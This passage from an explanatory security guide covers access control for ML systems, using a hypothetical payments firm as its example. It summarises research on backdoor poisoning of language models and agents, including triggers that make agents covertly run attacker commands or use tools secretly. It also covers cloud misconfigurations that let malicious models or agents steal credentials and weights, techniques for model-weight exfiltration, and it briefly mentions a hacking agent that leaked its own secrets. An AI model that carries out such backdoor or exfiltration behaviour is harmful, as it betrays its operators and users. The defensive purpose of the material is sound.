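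AWS told Aqua that its services were "operating as expected". It nevertheless narrowed the default roles for all three and told affected customers by email that they needed to correct their existing roles. An account set up before the change may still have the broad role if nobody acted on the email.

Ray's automatic setup on AWS also created a role with full access to storage by default. Aqua Security had received no reply from Ray's security team when it published its findings. If the payments firm set up its cluster this way, any data scientist who could run a job on it might be able to overwrite the production model, regardless of the permissions in the firm's matrix.

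Unit 42 found two comparable problems in Google's Vertex AI. In the first, described in *ModeLeak*, anyone with permission to create a custom training job could run code under an identity that Google supplied. That identity could read, change and delete all the storage in the customer's project (a separate area within a cloud account), so the permission gave much more access than it appeared to.

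The second problem affected deployed models. Unit 42's researchers deployed a malicious model in their own test project. The identity it ran under let them see the other models deployed there, and they downloaded all of them. They also obtained the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which are small sets of extra weights produced by a customer's own training. Google's website did not let customers export these language models, but the malicious model could reach the storage where Google kept the adapters.

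The identity had only read permissions, so it could not change the other models, but read access is enough to steal them. A data scientist who deployed one malicious download could have exposed every model in the project.

Google has fixed both problems. Unit 42 still recommends keeping test and production systems apart and letting very few people deploy models to a project that contains sensitive ones. Under the payments firm's matrix, only the deploy job can deploy models. The firm should also check that its serve role can read only the fraud model, because someone implementing the table's "Read" entry could easily grant access to the whole storage account.

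### How much do short-lived credentials help?

A credential is anything that proves an identity or gives access, such as a password, key or token. Programmers traditionally created a key for a job and saved it in a settings file, where it might work for years. With short-lived credentials, the job proves its identity to the cloud provider when it starts and receives a token that expires after a set time, such as an hour. A job that runs longer requests another token. Nobody needs to store a permanent key, and a token that ends up in published code has usually expired by the time a stranger finds it.

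This would have prevented much of the danger that Lasso found. It would have suited Microsoft's researchers less well, because they wanted the public to be able to download their models for years, and a link that expired after an hour would not have allowed that. They needed a separate, read-only storage account containing only the public models, and Wiz recommends separate accounts for this reason.

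Short-lived credentials do little against malicious code that is already running. In the Vertex AI attack, the malicious model used the identity of the machine it ran on. Code in that position can request a new token when the old one expires, just as the legitimate program can. A short expiry time limits how long a leaked token is dangerous, but the firm also needs to restrict the role's permissions to limit what an intruder can do during a break-in.

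### What access logs can reveal

Neither protection shows who has used a permission, but an access log does. For each request, it records the identity that made it, the file, the operation, the time and whether the request succeeded. While all 40 identities share a role, the payments firm's log may show only that the role read the fraud model. With separate roles and service accounts, the log can show that the serve job read it.

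The matrix also makes the log easier to use. Only the deploy job should write to the production folder and only the serve job should read it, so the firm can set an alert for any other request, including refused ones. The serve job normally reads the model when a server starts, so the firm should also investigate reads at unusual times, such as one at 3 a.m. with no restart.

Logs have gaps, however. According to Wiz, Azure customers have to turn on detailed logging separately for each storage account, and it costs more for busy accounts. The logs show a SAS token only once somebody uses it, so an administrator cannot use them to find an unused token in a public repository. An intruder who copies the weights from the serve job's memory leaves no new entry in the storage log, because the copying does not read the file again.

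An alert may also come too late, since copying a fraud model might take only seconds. The log still helps the firm work out afterwards what the intruder took. The firm should keep it in a separate account where none of the four engineers can delete entries alone. Otherwise an engineer who briefly took the deploy role could erase the evidence.

### Agents that act for several people

An AI agent that uses tools also needs credentials, and it complicates the matrix because it may act for people with different permissions. Suppose the payments firm introduces an agent that answers questions about models and starts training runs. The agent can read the release record and the datasets. A reviewer who isn't allowed to read the datasets asks it to list some customers' payments. If the software checks only the agent's permissions, the reviewer gets the list.

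Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to do something that the person asking could not do directly. By 2026, CoSAI's risk map included a control for this. At each step, the agent should have only the permissions that both it and the person it is acting for possess:

```
agent:     read release record, read datasets, start training
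reviewer:  read release record, read development area, approve
allowed:   read release record
```

The agent cannot read the datasets or approve a model for the reviewer. If it passes part of the task to another agent, the same rule applies again, so permissions can never grow. Kuhn and colleagues proposed the same kind of intersection for roles and attribute rules.

The rule also limits the damage if hidden instructions in a document mislead the agent, because the agent still cannot do more than the person who asked. This gives little protection if that person is an engineer whose administrator role is active, so engineers should use the agent in a session with only the operator role. Some agents run overnight without a request from anyone, and each of these needs its own narrow role.

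CoSAI's other controls for agents extend measures that the payments firm already uses for models and jobs. The organisation should register each agent in an inventory before giving it credentials, and cancel those credentials when it suspends or retires the agent. Each agent should have its own credentials instead of sharing a pool, so that the log shows which agent acted. Replacing an agent's language model should also cancel the agent's credentials automatically, since the new model may behave differently from the approved one.

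CoSAI wants an agent that serves several customers to use a separate credential for each customer, lasting no longer than a single task or session. Agents can leak secrets without being told to, as a hacking agent did in November 2026 when it published its own API key and database password. An expired key would have been much less useful to whoever found it.

Default settings can undermine these controls for agents, as they did for ordinary jobs. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) examined agents running on Vertex AI, where Google gave each agent a default identity that could read all the storage in the customer's project. Unit 42 built a malicious agent that revealed this identity's credentials, then used those credentials to read the project's data. The credentials also let the researchers download private container images belonging to Google, though Google confirmed that the researchers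 could not have altered the images it uses in production.

The agent's token also listed Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive among the services the agent might contact, and customers could not remove any of them. But the agent would have needed further permission to open anyone's email or files, and Google does not grant that by default.

Google responded by documenting the default identities more clearly, and it recommends that customers replace them with their own service accounts. It has also changed how developers deploy agents, but Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default identity's access to storage. A customer who wants an agent with few permissions therefore has to know about the default and create a narrower account before deploying the agent.

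## How far do these controls prevent data poisoning?

The payments firm's new access roles stop its data scientists from relabelling past frauds as honest purchases in the stored datasets. But the fraud model's training labels come partly from customers' dispute reports, so any cardholder can still influence them by filing a dispute or choosing not to.

### Three routes into the training data

An attacker can change data in the firm's own storage, change a source before the firm collects data from it, or send harmful data through a channel that the firm deliberately keeps open. The controls help much more against some of these attacks than others.

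| Route | Example at the payments firm | Access controls | Inventory, hashes and logs | Secure-by-default tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | An intruder relabels past frauds as honest | Stop anyone without write permission | Reveal the change and which identity made it | Stop a malicious model file from making the change with its victim's permissions |
| A source, before collection | Someone alters the merchant list on the broker's computers | Do not reach the broker's computers | Reveal the change if the broker published a hash before it; otherwise only help to trace affected models | Can check published hashes during the download |
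| A permitted channel | Criminals pay their own shop with their own cards and never dispute the payments, so that the shop looks honest | Can limit who contributes and how much | Record who contributed what, so that the firm can remove it later | Little effect |

Access controls are strongest against changes to stored data, and the firm can enforce them on its own. The other two routes are open to people with no permissions at the firm. The risk they pose depends partly on how much harmful data an attacker needs.

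### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers used to measure poisoning by the percentage of training data that the attacker controlled, often 0.1 per cent. For a large language model, that is an enormous amount of text, so attacks seemed to become less practical as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged this assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights).

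The researchers followed the normal practice of training larger models on more text, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

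The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference. Fine-tuning a Llama model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger showed the same pattern. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

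Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". The researchers chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the model further. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

A separate experiment suggests that further training can weaken a backdoor. Researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German, then trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, unlike a developer facing an unknown backdoor.

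### Do more harmful backdoors need more documents?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

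The backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. When 0.1 per cent of the original text was poisoned and the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the largest agents issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test requests. On a single try, the rate was about 51 per cent. With a trigger made of rare characters, the rate over 32 tries was only 10.5 per cent.

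But 0.1 per cent was roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, one run of the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests over 32 tries, and the smaller models almost never did. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning a language model, and getting a model to take a harmful action may require many times more.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent use its tools secretly, also found that a higher number of poisoned examples was needed. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the number needed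 varies with the behaviour and the training method.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through public comments on websites. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the web pages they sampled. Of the comments they planted in saved copies of such pages, 71.9 per cent survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

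```
0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%
```

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with software that posts automatically. However, their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 2025 study, so 250 comments might not plant even the gibberish backdoor.

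They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models came to prefer that company. Later training on clean conversations weakened the preference, especially in larger models. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Both results may be right, because the first team measured a mild preference and Hu and colleagues measured a response to a trigger. Both teams tested models much smaller than today's leading ones.

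### Why spot checks cannot replace control over writing

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, 250 of them harmful, and reviewers read a random sample of 10,000. Each harmful document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is:

```
0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78
```

The sample therefore has about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one. To raise this to 95 per cent, the reviewers would have to read about 119,000 documents, which would take one person about a year of full-time work at a minute per document.

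Reviewers would also have to recognise a harmful document. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching one in the original sample would fall to about 12 per cent. Gibberish is easy to spot, but the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine repair. A reviewer who finds one such document still has to find the others.

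Software can check all 10 million documents instead of a sample. If it wrongly removed one harmless document in a thousand, the developer would lose about 10,000 documents, which hardly matters in a collection of this size. Automatic filtering is therefore worthwhile, but it works only if some feature distinguishes harmful text from harmless text.

Restricting who can write to a data store can keep poisoned documents out without anyone having to detect them. A person without write permission cannot add one document, let alone 250, however innocent the documents look. The developer still needs to filter and review text from outside sources, because it cannot control who writes that text.

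### Web links that later lead to different pictures

Some public image datasets are lists of web links. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million links with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Publishers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. But whoever controls a web address can change the picture after the publisher has added the link.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could cheaply poison a dataset made up of web links. Website names expire if their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them and change the content at those links. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the dataset's publisher and later users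 see different content at the same link.

Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misidentified a picture of their choice in 60 per cent of trials. They also bought some expired domain names to count downloads, without serving any harmful images, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none.

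Hashes can detect the change if the publisher records one for each image when it first collects the link. The user's software can then discard any downloaded image whose hash differs.

But a hash also changes when a website shrinks a picture or saves it in another format. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from CC3M, a 2018 dataset, with those at the same links in 2023. About 2.9 million of the 3.3 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have thrown away 1.8 million pictures, probably almost all of them harmless.

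Perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look similar, would keep more of these images. But an attacker can alter a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes offer little protection against deliberate tampering.

After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, and four from LAION. The researchers also added hash checking to the most popular download program, but users had to turn it on, so the program was not secure by default. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the research first appeared, still had no hashes when the final version of the paper came out in 2024.

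Hashes do not help if the content was already harmful when the publisher collected it. Wikipedia publishes regular copies of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict roughly when each article would be copied. The attacker could insert false text just before then, and it would stay in the copy even if editors corrected the live article minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way, though limits on editing would probably prevent anything on that scale. Waiting a day before finalising each copy, and including corrections from trusted editors, would remove much of the false text.

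### Finding the change and recovering from it

On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and foreign partners published guidance on protecting training data (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but cannot change old ones. Anyone who revises data stores the result as a new entry and signs it. Before each training run, the organisation checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the whole database.

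Suppose the payments firm follows this advice and notices in November that its fraud model approves nearly every payment to one shop. It could investigate in five steps.

1. It compares the stored versions of the training data and finds that 300 payments to the shop changed from "fraudulent" to "honest" in early October.
2. The write log shows that the ingest job's identity made the change at 2 a.m., when the job was not due to run. The log of role changes shows that an engineer's account had just taken that role.
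3. The firm checks everything else that this account wrote, since the attacker may have changed more than one dataset.
4. It follows the lineage graph to every model that depends on the altered data and takes those models out of service.
5. It restores the last good version of the data, reinstates an older model if a clean one exists, and trains a replacement.

Without stored versions, the firm would know something was wrong but might not know which labels to restore. If it didn't have the log, it might repair those 300 labels and leave the attacker's other changes in place. However, keeping every version has drawbacks, and the NSA accepts that organisations sometimes need to delete old material.

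The firm should train the replacement from a point before the bad data entered, rather than train the poisoned model further on clean data. Clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents remained after it. Starting again is cheap for a fraud model, but for a large language model it could mean repeating most of an extremely expensive training run, so the developer might be tempted by a partial repair.

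The NSA suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually result from changes in the world, while sudden ones are more likely to result from an attack. This guidance looks weaker in light of later research. Watching for sudden changes may catch crude poisoning, but a backdoor need not affect ordinary performance at all. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

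The guidance also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples. In the 250-document study and *SilentCall*, extra clean data gave little or no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even make the poisoning more effective.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

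The clean lists probably provided a contrast. With only Michael's lists, the model could have learned to connect German with either his name or number lists in general, and the ordinary lists ruled out the second connection. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect on its own, so the NSA's advice may still work in some cases. But the NSA suggests making the extra data from small variations of existing examples, which could easily provide the same kind of contrast.

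### Data that was harmful when the firm approved it

These methods can reveal changes made to data after the firm approved it but, like a model's signature, they can't reveal harm that was already there. The criminals who never disputed payments to their own shop did not alter any records. Their payments were real, and the ingest job copied them correctly.

The NSA says organisations should protect user feedback to the same standard as other training data. That prevents people from altering feedback after it arrives, but not from sending misleading feedback. The payments firm could limit how much any one shop or group of linked cards can influence the labels. It could also wait several weeks before training on new payments, because genuine customers often report fraud late. Criminals could still get around these limits, but they would need more cards and more time.

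Language-model developers have similar channels. Souly and colleagues point out that these developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor. Signing each contractor's work would at least let the developer remove all of that contractor's examples after discovering an attack.

Better checks before approval help catch obvious errors, but the NSA calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor". Clarke and colleagues also found that a dataset can look harmless, pass a test in which a model trains on it alone, and still create a backdoor when combined with other data. Developers should therefore test models trained on the full mixture as well as approve each dataset separately, but these tests would reveal a backdoor only if they happened to include its trigger.

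Since some harmful data will probably get through, it makes sense to limit what a poisoned model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and requiring a person's approval for risky ones. The payments firm could similarly hold unusually large payments to new shops for review, whatever score the fraud model gives them.

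## How far do these controls prevent model theft?

Access controls should work better against theft of the payments firm's fraud model than against data poisoning. An attacker can poison training data without touching the firm's systems, but to steal the model's weights they have to reach a copy held by the firm or its cloud provider, which hold every copy. The controls can't block all access, however, because some program has to read the model for it to be used.

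### Permission to read is permission to copy

When a program reads a model file, the storage service sends it the contents and cannot control what it does with them. The program may use the weights to score payments, save them elsewhere or send them to a stranger, and the storage log records the same read in each case. The original file stays in place, so nothing appears to be missing. This is why the malicious model on Vertex AI could copy neighbouring models with read permission alone, and why leaked Hugging Face tokens exposed private models.

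Each extra copy of a model is another place to steal it from. Fraud 14 exists in the candidate area, the production folder, the container image, each server's memory and probably a backup. The image is easy to overlook. The firm's new roles stop modellers from reading the production folder, but anyone who can download the image can extract the same weights. The firm could search its storage for files with the hash in the inventory, but this would miss copies inside an image or converted to another format.

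### RAND's attack categories and security levels

The US research organisation RAND interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on theft of the most advanced models. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief therefore avoids most of the expense and can use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

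RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights and groups them into nine categories. These categories give a good idea of where secure tools, inventories and access controls would help, although RAND does not assess these measures as a group.

| Attack category | Example | Likely help from the three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in outdated software | Safer tools close some ways in, such as unsafe model files |
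| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Narrow roles limit what the password opens |
| Undermining the access-control system | Exploiting a flaw in the login software | Little, because the control itself has failed |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less protected copy | An inventory can reveal the copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | Imitating a model from its answers | Access controls can limit who asks questions |
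| Reaching protected data or networks | Picking up signals that hardware gives off | Almost none |
| Physical access | Breaking into a data centre | Almost none |
| Supply chain | Tampering with software that the organisation uses | An inventory and signatures help with known components |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | Narrow roles leave fewer people worth bribing |

RAND also warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a bribed engineer could still steal the model from a firm with excellent login software.

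The report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe increasingly capable attackers and the measures that would probably stop them. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Restrict and log access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops; monitor copies |
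| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep a few central copies; allow nobody to read them directly |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Cap outgoing data in hardware; encrypt weights in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network or in specialised hardware |

Centralising copies starts to matter at SL2, because an organisation cannot guard or monitor copies that it doesn't know about. At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies. Anyone who needs a new one, for example to set up another data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive.

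RAND also suggests limits on the number of people with each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with a limit on how much data comes out, 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 could copy the weights.

A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each identity at the payments firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling into an attacker's hands, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker gets at least one is:

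```
40 identities:  1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%
8 identities:   1 − 0.99⁸  ≈ 8%
```

Giving fewer identities access to model weights leaves attackers fewer chances to steal them, even though break-ins are not independent, since one fake login page can fool several people. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

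### What has changed since 2024

RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original levels for weights but renames them WSL1 to WSL5. An organisation can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how also exists in documents, messages and researchers' heads, and somebody can give it away in a short conversation. The two kinds of protection overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

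*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft of March 2026) sets out detailed requirements for the highest level. It puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Only systems that need the weights, such as those for training and serving, run inside an enclave. Other research takes place outside it. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new hardware.

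### Narrow interfaces and approval by two people

Some programs have to read the weights, but people seldom need to. RAND's main recommendation at SL3 is a narrow interface between people and those programs that accepts a few kinds of request and never returns the weights. The payments firm's checkout system already works this way, sending payment details and receiving a score.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise recommends that applications reach a model only through a narrow interface that has defences to detect or prevent theft.

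An interface can leak weights even if it has no "download" function. RAND gives the example of a program that returns one weight at a time, which someone could run repeatedly to copy the whole model. Researchers who can choose the formula that scores the model during training could also choose one whose results reveal the weights. Much of the software that researchers use to debug models or study their inner workings fails RAND's test because it gives full access.

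For this kind of work, RAND suggests either a server that limits its total output or an isolated room. In the room, engineers can use the weights freely, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage devices in or out. The room costs more and is hard to provide for a large research team.

The interface also needs maintenance, and a malicious change to its code could let an attacker download the model through it. RAND therefore recommends that at least two people approve each change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule. At SL4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours, because an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could otherwise propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

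### Encrypting weights in memory

Ordinary encryption protects stored model weights, but a server has to decrypt them before it can use them. An administrator or intruder who controls the server could then copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the machine's operating system cannot read.

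RAND says the protected hardware should generate the key that decrypts the model's weights and never release it. The hardware should run only code that people have audited and signed in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answer, but has no function that returns the weights or the key.

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported this approach, but in mid-2024 the technology for AI processors was not ready for routine use. Those processors also lacked protection against physical attacks.

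Nearly two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell AI processors did not control their own memory isolation but relied on a trusted environment in the computer's main processor. Manufacturers still did not promise protection against physical attacks. Existing systems also did not prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations to get data out. Encrypted memory can therefore make theft much harder for someone who has taken over a server, but an organisation should not rely on it alone.

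### How long would a capped theft take?

The other protections are meant to stop an attacker from reaching the weights. A cap on outgoing data is for cases where one of them has failed, and it limits how fast data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that a cap is appealing because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

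Suppose a cap allows 1 megabyte per second. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by that rate:

```
1 terabyte:    1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB/s = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days
14 gigabytes:     14,000 MB ÷ 1 MB/s =    14,000 seconds ≈ 3.9 hours
```

A cap protects large models better than small ones, because a security team has a reasonable chance of noticing a transfer that runs at full speed for 11 days but could easily miss one that finishes overnight. A 50-megabyte fraud model would take 50 seconds to copy out, so a cap at this rate would be almost useless to the payments firm.

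A thief can also compress the model before copying it out. Models often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND points out that versions with 4 bits per weight still work fairly well. That would cut the 11.6 days to 2.9 and the 3.9 hours to 58 minutes. In some designs, a quarter of the weights may also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises organisations to set their caps as if a model were at most a tenth of its actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also describes compression as a serious help to thieves, and strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences.

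Extra copies of the model also weaken a cap. If ten data centres each hold the 1-terabyte model behind a cap of 1 megabyte per second, an attacker who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in about 28 hours.

Allowances for individual researchers add up in the same way. RAND suggests that each might receive 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months, or take a 4-bit version in five months.

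Lowering the cap would also restrict legitimate answers, which leave by the same route. For SL4, RAND suggests capping total output each year at about 5 per cent of the model's size, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 270 English words, per second. This might be plenty for a research team, but a popular chatbot has to serve far more people at once. For the 14-gigabyte model, the limit would be fewer than four words per second for all users together.

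RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Both views seem defensible, because a cap works well for a large model that produces little output but badly for a small model that produces a lot.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text usually compresses much better than weights, so compressing the model's answers would allow a lower cap on outgoing data. It also proposes having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply outside the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for instance by removing the model's written reasoning.

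Their draft would enforce the limit in hardware, so an intruder who controlled the software could not raise it. Larger transfers would require encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, and that the method works only if models are much larger than the outputs people need from them.

A cap is also more useful if outgoing data is checked, because an intruder could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs for this and requiring every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request. The server then could not start sending data by itself, though an outside accomplice could still send it requests.

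### What frontier developers say they do

Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, and singled out "preliminary" limits on outgoing data as more unusual. It aimed to eventually lower those limits so far that a thief would find it very hard to remove a model before somebody noticed.

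According to the accompanying report from Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request at that moment. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic said outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early designs, and that partners who host its models must have equivalent controls.

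Anthropic's standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by state-backed groups, but not sophisticated insiders or targeted attacks by states. This roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3, although Anthropic excluded some insiders whom RAND might include. The report does not give the cap on outgoing data, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

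Anthropic replaced the policy behind this standard with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The new policy relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and other goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it but describes them as "no hard commitments".

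Anthropic removed some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and gave the complete version to its board and full-time employees. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. According to Anthropic's policy history, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request external reviews of Anthropic's regular risk reports since April 2026.

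Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has used RAND's levels more directly, recommending protections from roughly SL2 to SL4 depending on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. These recommendations are targets and do not show what protection the company has in place.

There is little independent evidence. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that companies do not publish the information. The estimate may also be out of date.

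A developer also has to control what partners such as contractors can reach, because they can be a weak point even when its own systems are sound. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, access given to an outside contractor let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model does not require having its weights, and the article does not report that anyone copied them.

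### Keeping weights apart from other systems

Suppose an intruder breaks into the payments firm's sales and administration systems. If the firm keeps its weights somewhere else, the intruder might get customers' contact details but should not be able to reach the fraud model.

This kind of separation gives little protection if a machine in one part of the network holds working credentials for the others. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the attacker used stolen credentials to move into several internal clusters. The payments firm should therefore make sure that nothing on its office network, or on machines that open downloaded files, can log in to the storage that holds its models.

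### Imitation and attackers with state resources

An attacker can also imitate a model without having its file, for instance by training another model on the original's answers (distillation). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also cites research showing that a model's answers can gradually reveal its approximate weights or details of its design.

Roles, signatures and encrypted memory do nothing against distillation, because the attacker uses the service as intended, by asking it questions. A cap on outgoing data helps little, since a useful set of answers can be far smaller than the model. The owner can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but an attacker can spread the questions over many accounts. The attacker's copy may still be incomplete, because if the original refuses dangerous requests, the copy may not learn from its answers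 how to fulfil them.

States can use methods that few companies are prepared for. RAND identified eight kinds of attack that were probably infeasible for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for state-backed groups. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could place an agent in the company or tamper with hardware before delivery.

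In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The task force behind the 2026 draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but is still unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

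The payments firm has little reason to attempt any of this. The people most likely to want its fraud model are criminals who hope to learn which payments it approves. Keeping only a few well-guarded copies and limiting access to a short list of people would give the firm most of the protection it needs against them.
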